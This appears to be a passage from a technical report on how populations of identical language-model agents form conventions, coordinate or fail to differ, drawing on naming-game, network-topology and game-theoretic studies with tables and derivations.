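In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents leaned slightly against small majorities. With a fixed β, a group could agree as long as it had fewer than about e^(2β) agents. But for most models β fell as the group grew, so the limit was lower. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the necessary value at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

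These results fit the theory of noisy choice well. Best response alone predicts consensus in a fully linked group of any size. When agents make errors, the prediction depends on the error rate, and the more capable models made fewer errors. All ten models are from 2023 or 2024, so the limits on group size are probably out of date.

Most choices that agents face have names that mean something. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 2025, and 100 pairs of opinions, such as cats against dogs. They added a preference h to the formula:

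1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

An agent now favors the first option when m is above −h, so its threshold moves from 1/2 to (1 − h)/2. A group can stay on the option its members like less if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2, this limit is about 0.27, so either option can keep its majority as long as the threshold is between about 37% and 63%. At β = 3, the range widens to about 28% to 72%, because agents that follow the majority more closely can keep choosing an option they like even less.

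With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 that started evenly divided between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always settled on renewable energy, and so did groups that started with a large majority for fossil fuels. The starting state did matter for "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided settled on self-identification, but nearly all groups that started with 90% on biological sex classification stayed with it. The starting state mattered for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

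So a population can settle on an option that most of its agents would reject if they chose alone. The theory predicts this when agents care enough about matching. ScienceAlert suggests a practical case in which coding agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it's already common in the codebase.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, returned to the naming game to study how the number of agents affects the outcome. Querying a model at every meeting is expensive, so they worked out each model's policy in advance. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and for each one they recorded the probability that the model gives each word. Simulated agents then drew words from these probabilities, and the results closely matched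 those of groups that queried the models directly.

The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, released between May 2024 and March 2025. Each group again ran on one model. The eleven word pairs, such as "he" and "she", had social meanings.

In the classical naming game, interaction can only strengthen a preference that agents already have. Interaction between language models could also create a preference or reverse one. A single Llama agent was more likely to say "straight" than "gay", but groups of six or more were more likely to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference, but QwQ and Phi groups tended to settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

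The larger the group, the more predictable the winner. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", the probability that "African" won was:

| Number of agents | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance early meetings can decide which word wins. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and even a slight tendency in the agents' policies pushes every run in the same direction. For every model and word pair that could settle, Flint and colleagues found a group size above which the same word always won. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

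This could produce monoculture across separate populations. If two companies each run a large population on the same model with the same instructions, both populations may adopt the same convention even if the two never interact. Under the theory in which all words are equal, they would have only a 50% chance of matching.

Large Llama groups never settled on either word in the pairs "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", because neither consensus was stable in either pair. With "less" and "more", when nearly everyone says the same word, each stray use of the other word leads on average to more than one further stray use, so disagreement grows. With "old" and "young", one consensus is unstable in this way and the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable.

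A coordinating agent that best-responds would never leave a consensus, but these Llama agents sometimes said the rarer word even when they mostly remembered the other one. The incentive to match was the same as for every other pair, so the failure must come from the model's policy.

### Memory and the network can work against each other

All these agents could meet or observe anyone in their group. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents on fixed networks, where each could meet only three neighbours. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, have short paths between agents and little clustering. The four they call centralised have longer paths and tighter clusters.

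The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. They chose from ten letters, and a check of 2,000 first choices showed no significant bias toward any letter. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds. In each round, the two agents on one random link played, so each agent had about 200 meetings in total. There were 18 runs for each combination of network and memory length, or 432 in all.

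| Memory | Networks | Meetings that succeeded at the end | Rounds before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decentralised | 99.6% | 419 |
| 2 | Centralised | 94.2% | 926 |
| 5 | Decentralised | 91.5% | 482 |
| 5 | Centralised | 90.6% | 284 |
| 10 | Decentralised | 85.2% | 615 |
| 10 | Centralised | 89.1% | 190 |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert count a run as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if that level is two or three letters, so a population can settle without agreeing on one letter.

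A high success rate doesn't mean that the population agrees, either. Each network has 24 links. If two groups use different letters and only two links run between them, the other 22 join agents that use the same letter, so about 92% of meetings succeed without a consensus. Someone who monitored only pairs of agents could easily miss the split.

Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and at each memory length more letters remained on the centralised networks than on the decentralised ones. Yet with a memory of 10, meetings succeeded more often on the centralised networks, probably because their clusters have few links between them, so agents that use different letters rarely meet.

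Cohesive groups explain part of this. An agent with two of its three links inside a group that shares its letter has no reason to switch. But such splits are possible on the decentralised networks too. One comes from taking the shortest closed loop of agents, which has at most six in a network of this size, and adding any agent with at least two links into the group until no such agent is left. The loop starts with one outgoing link per agent, and each addition reduces the number of outgoing links, so at most six agents can join. At least four therefore remain outside, each with at least two links to other outsiders. If the two groups use different letters, no agent gains by switching.

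Best response alone therefore doesn't explain why agents with a memory of 2 nearly always ended up matching on the decentralised networks. Their short memory may be the reason. Suppose an agent has two neighbours inside its group who always say one letter, and one outside who always says another. It meets them equally often and says the letter it remembers hearing most, choosing at random if there's a tie. If it could see all three neighbours at once, it would never say the outsider's letter. Relying on memory, it will say that letter 33% of the time with a memory of 2, 21% with a memory of 5 and 14% with a memory of 10.

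A short memory works like a high error rate at the borders between groups, and these errors can break up a split. A longer memory brings the agent closer to best response, so more splits last.

This may also help explain why memory had opposite effects on settling time. On the decentralised networks, the agents were mostly converging on one or a few letters, and a long memory slowed them down because they could still see old letters. On the centralised networks, agents with a long memory soon fixed on their own cluster's letter, so the population quickly settled into a split. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that agents with a memory of 2 on the centralised networks had too little history to commit to a local letter.

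In all eight networks, agents that linked separate parts of the network had fewer successful meetings than the others. Agents in tight clusters had more, especially if they had long memories.

### Fictitious play

To find out what rule the agents followed, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two standard rules. One is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. An agent following it assumes that its next partner will choose each letter as often as past partners did. If a letter makes up a share p of the partners' choices the agent remembers, its expected payoff is 150p − 50, and the agent picks the letter with the highest expected payoff.

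Under reinforcement learning, the agent instead scores each letter by the average points it earned when it chose that letter. A letter it hasn't tried gets a score of 0.

Suppose an agent remembers these five meetings:

| Meeting | Agent's letter | Partner's letter | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | M | −50 |
| 2 | P | M | −50 |
| 3 | R | M | −50 |
| 4 | P | M | −50 |
| 5 | P | P | 100 |

Four of the five partners said M, so under fictitious play the expected payoff is 70 points for M and −20 for P, and the choice is M. Responding to the last action gives P. Reinforcement learning scores P at −12.5, R at −50, and M and the seven letters that nobody has said at 0, so it picks one of those eight letters at random.

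Fictitious play is still myopic, but one unusual meeting doesn't necessarily change the agent's choice, as it can when the agent responds only to the last action. If the agent remembers only one meeting, the two rules are the same.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert allowed for errors by giving both rules a logit response, and fitted the amount of randomness separately for each run. At all three memory lengths, fictitious play gave a higher probability than reinforcement learning did to the letters that agents chose, and its advantage was largest at a memory of 2. This makes sense because an agent learns from a failed meeting which letter its partner used. Fictitious play uses that information, while reinforcement learning records only that the agent's own letter failed.

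The two rules were about equally good at predicting a set of likely letters, especially once neighbours had started to agree. An agent that keeps succeeding with one letter has also been hearing that letter, so both rules predict that it will keep using it.

The pattern also appears in other models. When the researchers gave them 240 of the recorded memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94%. They didn't rerun whole populations on those models, though, and small differences in policy can grow through interaction, as they did with "her" and "his".

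Fictitious play also ignores the order of meetings and treats all words alike. Llama 3.1 did neither in the Q and M experiment, where the order of meetings made a large difference when an agent remembered one of each letter.

### When networks change the winner

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from the four models and ran them on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared a fully linked population with three sparser networks. The first had hubs with many links, the second had few such hubs, and in the third every agent had exactly four neighbours. The agents again chose between two words and remembered five meetings.

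Populations of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ agents generally agreed fastest when fully linked and slowest when each agent had four neighbours. In populations of 10,000 QwQ agents, those with four neighbours each took from 1.3 times as long as the fully linked population (for "Mexican" and "American") to 12.2 times as long (for "she" and "he"). But with 16 neighbours each, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama didn't follow this pattern, and for three word pairs the order was reversed.

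This may seem to contradict the earlier result that a risk-dominant action takes over much faster on a circle than in a fully linked population. But that result is about leaving an established convention, whereas these agents start with empty memories and no convention to overturn. (Stubborn minorities can overturn established conventions too, and how many agents this takes depends on the model, the words and the minority's position in the network.)

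Hubs settled only a little before other agents, although they had far more meetings. In a network of 10,000 agents, the most connected had about 12.6 times as many links as the least connected. The most connected typically reached a given success rate in about two thirds of the time the least connected took, after roughly eight times as many meetings. An agent with many links can't coordinate reliably while its neighbours still disagree with each other.

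In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always settled, the same word won most runs on every network. In the two exceptions, both with GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. With "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs in fully linked populations of 1,000 and every run in larger ones. But when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all with 100,000. With "tall" and "short", "tall" almost always won in fully linked populations, but "short" won at least 94.5% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. The reversals became more consistent in larger populations, so they can't be due to chance.

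This is hard to explain with a fixed preference. If every agent gets the same extra payoff for saying "she", the state in which everyone says "she" has the highest potential on any network, so changing the network should not change which word is favoured in the long run. But if the preference depends on memory, the network can change which word is favoured by changing what agents remember. Agents with four neighbours keep meeting the same partners, so their memories contain different patterns from those of agents that nearly always meet strangers.

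The clearest evidence that repeated meetings matter comes from the pair "young" and "old", one of the two pairs on which large Llama groups had never settled.

| Network | Average links per agent | Runs that settled, 1,000 agents | Runs that settled, 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | All others | 0% | 0% |
| Many-link hubs | About 9 | 7% | 0% |
| Few hubs | About 5 | 100% | 100% |
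| Four neighbours each | 4 | 100% | 100% |

Passaro and colleagues then kept each agent's number of links the same but reshuffled its neighbours before every meeting. The population now never settled on either of the two networks where it always had before. So having few neighbours isn't enough unless they stay the same. Two neighbours that meet repeatedly can fill each other's memories with one word, which probably protects their agreement from other words used elsewhere in the network.

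Even small populations settled much faster when agents had fixed neighbours. When a fully linked Llama population grew from 100 to 200 agents, the average time to settle on "young" or "old" rose from 187 to 2,160 population rounds. With four fixed neighbours each, it rose from 38 to 51. But even with fixed neighbours, populations choosing between "more" and "less" settled in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with larger populations.

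Pairs that settle anyway usually do so more slowly when neighbours are fixed. Reshuffling the neighbours typically shortened the time to agreement by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours can support a local agreement that conflicts with the rest of the population, as cohesive groups do in the theory.

### Which predictions hold up?

The theory is most accurate about whether agents will agree. Language models with a reason to match usually end up in action monoculture if they can all meet, and many do so even without a reward. Clusters make splits more likely to last. A strong enough tendency to follow the majority can keep a population on an option its agents like less.

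The theory is worse at predicting which action will win. When two words have equal payoffs, chance should decide between them, but in large populations the model's policy almost always does. The reversals show that the theory can't account for this just by assigning each model a fixed preference for certain words, because the preference can depend on the agent's memory, and therefore on the size and shape of the network.

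Memory also undermines the guarantee that a population will settle, because that guarantee requires each agent to respond to what its neighbours are doing now. An agent that responds to its last five meetings may switch to a word that most of its neighbours have already dropped, which lowers the potential. This usually just delays agreement. But for Llama with the words "less" and "more", stray words kept spreading, and large populations didn't settle.

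The evidence has two main gaps. The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, and most answered without first reasoning at length. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, so current models may agree in even larger groups, but this finding offers little evidence about which words they would favor. Each population also ran on a single model, so these experiments can't show whether mixing models would make the winner less predictable.

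Asking one agent for its preference is a poor way to predict which convention a population will adopt. An operator would do better to record the model's choices across many possible memories, as Flint and colleagues did, and then simulate the population on the network it will use.

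## Can copies of one model act differently when difference is rewarded?

The naming game rewards matching, which shared training makes easier. When a game rewards differing instead, best response isn't enough to make two copies of one model choose different actions, because any reason one copy has for choosing an action is also a reason for the other. Over many rounds, the copies could watch each other and adjust. In a single round where both choose at once, they can differ only by chance or because they received different inputs.

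### The limit for identical copies

Suppose two agents choose among n actions, and each draws its action independently from the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_n. The chance that both choose action k is p_k × p_k. Adding this up over all the actions gives the agreement rate:

Σ p_k²

Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer have an agreement rate of 1, so they never differ. If the model instead chooses among three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two copies choosing independently agree 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the time.

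The best the copies can do is to choose evenly. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

Σ p_k² − 1/n = Σ (p_k − 1/n)²

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when every action has probability 1/n. So the copies differ at most (n − 1)/n of the time, which is half the time with two actions and 90% with ten.

With more agents the limit is tighter. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that if N agents draw from the same probabilities over K targets, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

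(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If five agents each pick one of ten targets at random, they all pick different ones 30% of the time. Repetition also lowers the chance of success. Two copies that must divide eight targets between them, each taking one per step, get through all four steps without a clash at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27% of the time.

These limits hold however capable the model is, but only if the agents choose actions with the same probabilities. If one agent uses probabilities p and the other q, they choose the same action Σ p_k q_k of the time, which is zero if they have no possible action in common. Two copies of one model can have different probabilities if they receive different prompts.

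With more than two actions, differing should be easier than matching. Ballestero and colleagues point out that an agent choosing uniformly at random among n actions differs from the other agent with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other does. If it needs to match, the highest probability it can guarantee is 1/n.

### Models match more than people do

In the experiment described earlier, Ballestero and colleagues used 12 open questions, each in three versions, with no incentive, a reward for matching or a reward for differing. Each of the 16 models answered each version 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. The researchers also asked 301 people in the United States the questions. Each person saw one version and could earn a $1 bonus.

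| Average agreement rate | No incentive | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The first column measures baseline similarity. Copies of a model agreed about four times as often as people did when neither had any reason to agree. Some of this agreement came from models answering without much thought. Only the versions with a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly, and when the researchers added it to the version without a reward, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available.

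Both models and people changed their answers in the direction the incentives favored. But copies rewarded for differing still gave the same answer 27% of the time, about as often as if each had picked at random from four answers.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, since nobody in the experiment was paired with a copy of themselves. Even if each person is quite predictable, a crowd's answers can vary because its members differ. Pairs of different models are a closer equivalent, and their 8% is much nearer to the 4% for people.

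The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | No incentive | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded | Distinct answers in 50 tries, differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% | 18 |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% | 2 |

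Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the incentives. When differing paid, fifty people gave about 30 distinct answers, more than any of the models. The ten models that reason before answering agreed 17% of the time on average in that condition, compared with 44% for the other six. All 16 models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better, though no better than the limit allows.

Pairs of models that agreed more without an incentive also tended to agree more under both incentives. Baseline similarity therefore helps when agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ. (Ballestero and colleagues give hiring as a case where employers might want their screening models to differ.)

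### Focal points

Best response doesn't explain how two agents manage to name the same city. If an agent expects the other to choose evenly among n cities, every city gives it a 1/n chance of a match. People often solve this problem with a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1960.

Language models use focal points too, rather than just repeating their usual answers. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, models asked for any positive number gave 7 or 42 in 70% of cases and 1 in only 6%. When they were rewarded for matching, they gave 1 in 79% of cases.

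Different options may stand out to models than to people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. On the Amsterdam questions, the main group of seven models matched each other about as well as people did. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better, because some of the focal points depended on culture, while the models tended to choose the middle option. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people.

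The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two models, and more reasoning didn't help either one. One of them, GPT-oss-120B, often argued at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random. Choosing the first option works for two copies that see the list in the same order, but fails if they see it in different orders.

Focal points can't help two copies differ. Suppose a model's usual probabilities are 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and each copy best-responds to the other's usual behavior. If matching is rewarded, both choose A and succeed, but if differing is rewarded, both choose C because it's the rarest answer, and they match. If each copy then realises that the other will choose C, both move away from C, and they match again if both switch to A. Simultaneous revision fails in the same way, but here the failure happens in the agents' reasoning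 before either has acted.

The models' written reasoning fits this account. Ballestero and colleagues used another language model to classify it, and found that when differing was rewarded, most of it was about choosing an obscure answer, and less was about choosing at random. But the same answer will often seem obscure to both copies. The most common number was still 7, at 15%, although there are infinitely many to choose from.

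Yuan and colleagues found a similar problem when they told agents to predict each other's choice and respond to it. On the first step of their task, the agents predicted correctly about 92% of the time when both had to choose the same target, but only 34% of the time when they had to choose different targets, which is when they most needed accurate predictions.

### Reasoning about a copy

Best response treats the other agent's action as fixed. An agent that knows it faces a copy might instead assume that the copy will make the same decision it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s.

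Best-response and superrational reasoning lead to opposite choices in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting is therefore the best response, but a superrational agent cooperates because it considers only outcomes in which both players do the same thing.

In a game that rewards differing, this reasoning can still work if the agent chooses a rule instead of an action, since any action fails if the copy also takes it. If both copies read exactly the same text, the best rule they can share is to choose evenly at random, which reaches the limit of (n − 1)/n. They can do better if their texts differ in a way that both know about. For instance, if the texts label them "agent 1" and "agent 2", the rule "agent 1 takes the first action and agent 2 takes the second" always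 works.

Telling models that they face a copy doesn't reliably get them to use such a rule. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was using "an identical copy of you", the models wrote more about choosing at random, but agreement when differing was rewarded fell by only two percentage points. Agreement when matching was rewarded rose by about the same amount.

### Can models choose at random?

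Part of the difficulty is that language models are bad at choosing at random, even though chance plays a part in every word they produce. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. None did this reliably on its own, and showing them their previous choices didn't fix it. Giving them a random number generator helped a great deal.

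Foster also had the models play matching pennies. In the version where neither action had an advantage, the three models named above, playing the side that wins by matching, each chose the action listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so each was still chosen about 50% of the time over the whole experiment. An operator who saw only this average might think the models were choosing at random. Two copies that chose this way in a game that rewards differing, with the actions listed in the same order, would choose the same action about 94% to 97% of the time.

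Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of making copies vary more, including raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. At the highest temperatures, copies agreed less in all three versions of the questions, so they also got worse at matching. Even then, people were still better than models at differing and worse at matching.

The researchers also gave the models personas, such as a 31-year-old teacher, based on people in the human sample. This made copies behave more like people, though they still differed less often than people did. With personas, pairs of different models got no better at differing and got worse at matching.

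A third method worked better. The model listed up to 100 valid answers, then tried to choose one at random in a separate step. Agreement between copies fell from 26% to 12%. Choosing perfectly evenly would have given about 2% on average across the 12 questions, so the choices were still far from random.

Agreement was lower still, at 4%, when one copy chose from a list and the other tried to differ. This pair did better than two copies that both tried to be random, because its members followed different procedures and so no longer chose with the same probabilities.

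### Copies that did differ

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, seem at first to contradict these results. They tested 13 models in two-player games with between two and ten actions. Each model learned that the other player was running the same model, saw the payoffs, and wrote down a probability for each action. The researchers then worked out the expected joint payoff a and turned it into a score:

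- (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N
- (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N

O is the best possible joint payoff and W is the worst. N is the joint payoff in a symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same probabilities. If there are several such equilibria, N is the lowest of their joint payoffs. A score of 1 means the joint payoff is the best possible, 0 means it equals N, and −1 means it is the worst possible.

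GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven kinds of game, including anti-coordination. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five kinds. The other 11 were smaller open-weight models, and several, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination.

In the simplest game, each player has two actions, and the pair earns 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses evenly and the pair differs half the time, so N = 1/2, O = 1 and W = 0. A score of −0.5 means that the pair differs 25% of the time, which happens if both copies put about 85% on the same action. A model only had to write "50%" twice to score zero, so the negative score is not caused by difficulty choosing at random.

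A score of 0.86 means that the pair differs 93% of the time. Copies that share the same probabilities can't do this, because with two actions they differ at most half the time. With n actions they differ at most (n − 1)/n of the time, which is the equilibrium value, so they can't score above zero in a game of this kind. Uneven payoffs could change the maximum score somewhat, but they wouldn't let the copies differ more than half the time with two actions. The two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have received different text.

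The labels are the most likely explanation. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", although they later say that the copies had no player index to break the tie. They don't print their prompts, so the difference could also have been in how each copy saw the payoff table. In either case, a simple rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would be enough to break the tie.

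This would reconcile the two studies. Ballestero and colleagues gave both copies the same text, with no names or numbers, so the limit applied to them. In the later study, there was probably some difference between the copies, which the best models used and several smaller ones didn't. Those models were also newer, but even a more capable model can't exceed the limit without such a difference.

The same two models also scored well above zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where best response gives zero. This suggests they were reasoning about their copies, or at least cooperating for some reason other than best response.

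The researchers also ran games with two teams of two or three agents each, but only using the 11 smaller models. When agents could choose among three actions, most of these models scored below zero in nearly every kind of game.

### Deriving roles from the situation

Yuan and colleagues tested labels directly. In their main task, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B must take eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages. In the competitive version, a target counts only if exactly one agent chooses it. In the cooperative version, a target counts only if both agents choose it at the same step.

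Labels alone weren't enough to make the agents choose different targets. When the researchers called one agent Leader and the other Follower but didn't tell them how to use those names, the pair never finished the competitive task at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely word. Both agents chose the same target, saw that they had clashed, and chose the same target again.

The researchers' method, which they call Theory of Scene, tells each agent to work out three things:

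1. whether the roles or the situation already divide the work between the agents
2. whether each target needs both agents together, only one of them, or each in turn
3. how to divide the work, using an order that every agent can find for itself, such as the order of the list, and which part belongs to its own role

If the targets are numbered, for example, the Leader might take the odd ones and the Follower the even ones. Both agents derive the same plan and each carries out its own part, so they don't have to predict each other.

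The researchers varied the labels and the temperature. The table shows the share of competitive tasks that the agents finished.

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The agents succeeded every time in the cooperative version, with or without labels. So the labels mattered only when the agents had to act differently, and randomness worked poorly in their place.

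These tasks last several steps, so agents can recover from early clashes. The first step is closer to single-round play. In the competitive version, the two agents' first-step probabilities overlapped by 22%, so they could have chosen the same target at most 22% of the time. The overlap was 69% for agents that had the same labels but reasoned only about the most useful next action.

Identical agents can make their own labels instead of getting them from the operator. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a string of random bits, the agents share their strings in one round of messages, and they then take places in the order of the strings. If ten agents draw 20 bits each, the chance that any two strings are the same is about 0.004%. Language models would need a random-number tool for this because they are bad at choosing at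 random without one.

### When copies must sometimes match

A simple way to separate copies that favour the first option on a list is to show each one the list in a different order. Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one of their two agents. Agents that reasoned only about the next useful action then finished 95% of the competitive tasks, up from 41%, but none of the cooperative ones, down from 97%. With Theory of Scene, agents finished 99% of the competitive tasks and 93% of the cooperative ones, mostly because they could sort the targets by name instead of relying on the list.

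Different roles can cause similar trouble when copies need to agree on what a signal means. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light to tell Bob which it is. If Bob names the right animal, the pair gains 10 points, and if he names the wrong one, it loses 10. Nothing in the game settles which animal the light stands for. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

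GPT-5.2 in Alice's role removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical instance of the same model, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model behaved as if its copy would share its idea of the natural signal, but it had no consistent idea of what that signal was. An operator could avoid this by stating the signal's meaning in both prompts.

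## What happens when many agents revise at the same moment?

Over many rounds, copies of one model can see what happened and adjust. But the guarantee that such agents eventually stop changing their choices assumes that they revise one at a time, and software that runs many agents often collects all their answers before updating anything.

### Why the potential argument fails

Penna and Viennot use a simple example to show that two agents that both revise at every step may never settle. Two linked coordinating agents start with one on 0 and the other on 1, and a match is worth 1 to each. Each expects to gain 1 by switching. If only one switched, the potential would rise from 0 to 1 and they would stop. If both switch, they swap actions, the potential stays at 0, and they swap back in the next round.

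Suppose three anti-coordinating agents form a triangle, all start on 0, and r = 1/2. Each agent matches both neighbours and expects switching to 1 to end both matches. If only one agent switched, the other two would stay on 0. When all three switch at once, they all match again, so they keep switching together forever.

The proof for sequential revision works because each agent's neighbours keep their actions fixed while it switches. If two linked agents with the same action both switch at once, their actions still match, so neither gets the change it expected.

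The effect of simultaneous revision depends on the game. Suppose ten agents, all linked to each other, start with random actions and r = 1/2, and all revise in every round. Unless they start with exactly five on each action, every agent sees the same action in the majority. Coordinating agents all choose that action and reach consensus in one step. If the agents are anti-coordinating, they all choose the other action and then keep switching together. From an exact five–five split, coordinating agents swap actions forever, while anti-coordinating agents keep the actions they have. The chance of starting exactly even is 25% with ten agents and 8% with 100. Simultaneous revision in a fully linked population therefore usually does coordinating agents no harm, but it usually puts anti-coordinating agents into action monoculture in every round.

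### Cycles of two steps

If influence is mutual, simultaneous best response always ends in either an equilibrium or a two-step cycle, so each agent eventually either keeps one action or switches at every step. *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) credits the theorem to Goles and Olivos and, independently, to Poljak and Sura. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove it for coordinating agents with individual thresholds and extend their model to include links on which agents want to differ.

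Their proof turns the simultaneous process into a sequential one. It makes two copies of every agent, an "odd" one and an "even" one, and links the odd copy of i to the even copy of j whenever i and j are neighbours. The odd copies hold the population's actions at odd-numbered steps, and the even copies hold those at even-numbered steps. At each step, one set of copies responds to the other. No two copies in the same set are linked, so the result is the same whether they revise together or one after another. The potential of this doubled network therefore rises with every switch, and the switching must stop. The original population is then in equilibrium if the two sets hold the same actions, and otherwise it alternates between the two sets of actions.

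The argument requires that each link weigh the same in both directions and that the two agents it connects want the same thing from it. Otherwise, cycles can be longer. One coordinating and one anti-coordinating agent that revise together cycle through four steps, and three anti-coordinating agents in a triangle, each observing only the next, can cycle through six.

Qiu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how many steps anti-coordinating agents take to reach their final pattern when links have equal weight. They use a potential that depends on the population's actions at two successive steps. Its maximum and minimum differ by at most 4m − n, where m is the number of links and n the number of agents, and it falls by at least 1/2 at each step until the agents reach the final pattern. They therefore reach it in at most 8m − 2n steps. For one of the simulated networks, with 10,000 agents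 and 90,000 links, the bound is 700,000 steps, but the average in their simulations was about 13.

The limit also holds for agents that count their own last action. This is a little surprising, since the same agents can go through exponentially many states when they revise one at a time. Simultaneous revision makes their long-run pattern simpler, though that pattern is often a two-step cycle rather than an equilibrium.

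In games with a potential, simultaneous best response can reach an equilibrium instead of a two-step cycle. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, draw the payoffs at random. With two players and many actions, play quickly falls into a two-step cycle, but in simulations with three or more players it usually reaches an equilibrium. However, copies competing for one server all have the same reason to make the same move, which is rare when payoffs are random.

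### Random timing

The simplest fix is for agents to skip some of their turns at random. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) calls this best response with inertia. At each step, an agent revises with some probability p and otherwise repeats its last action.

Suppose two anti-coordinating agents are both on 0. They separate as soon as exactly one revises, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) at each step. Separating takes two steps on average at p = 0.5 and between five and six at p = 0.9, and it never happens at p = 1.

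The same idea works for any game with a potential. From any state, there is some chance that agents who gain by switching revise one at a time until the population reaches an equilibrium. This takes a limited number of switches, so the chance never falls below some fixed level, and the population eventually reaches an equilibrium. *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (2021) uses a similar argument for agents that know only roughly what the others are doing.

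However, "eventually" can mean a long time. Suppose 100 agents share two servers and are split 52 to 48. Each of the 52 agents on the fuller server would gain by moving alone, but only two need to move to balance the servers. If each revises with probability 0.3, about 16 move and the split becomes 36 to 64, which is more uneven than before. If each revises with probability 0.01, usually at most one moves.

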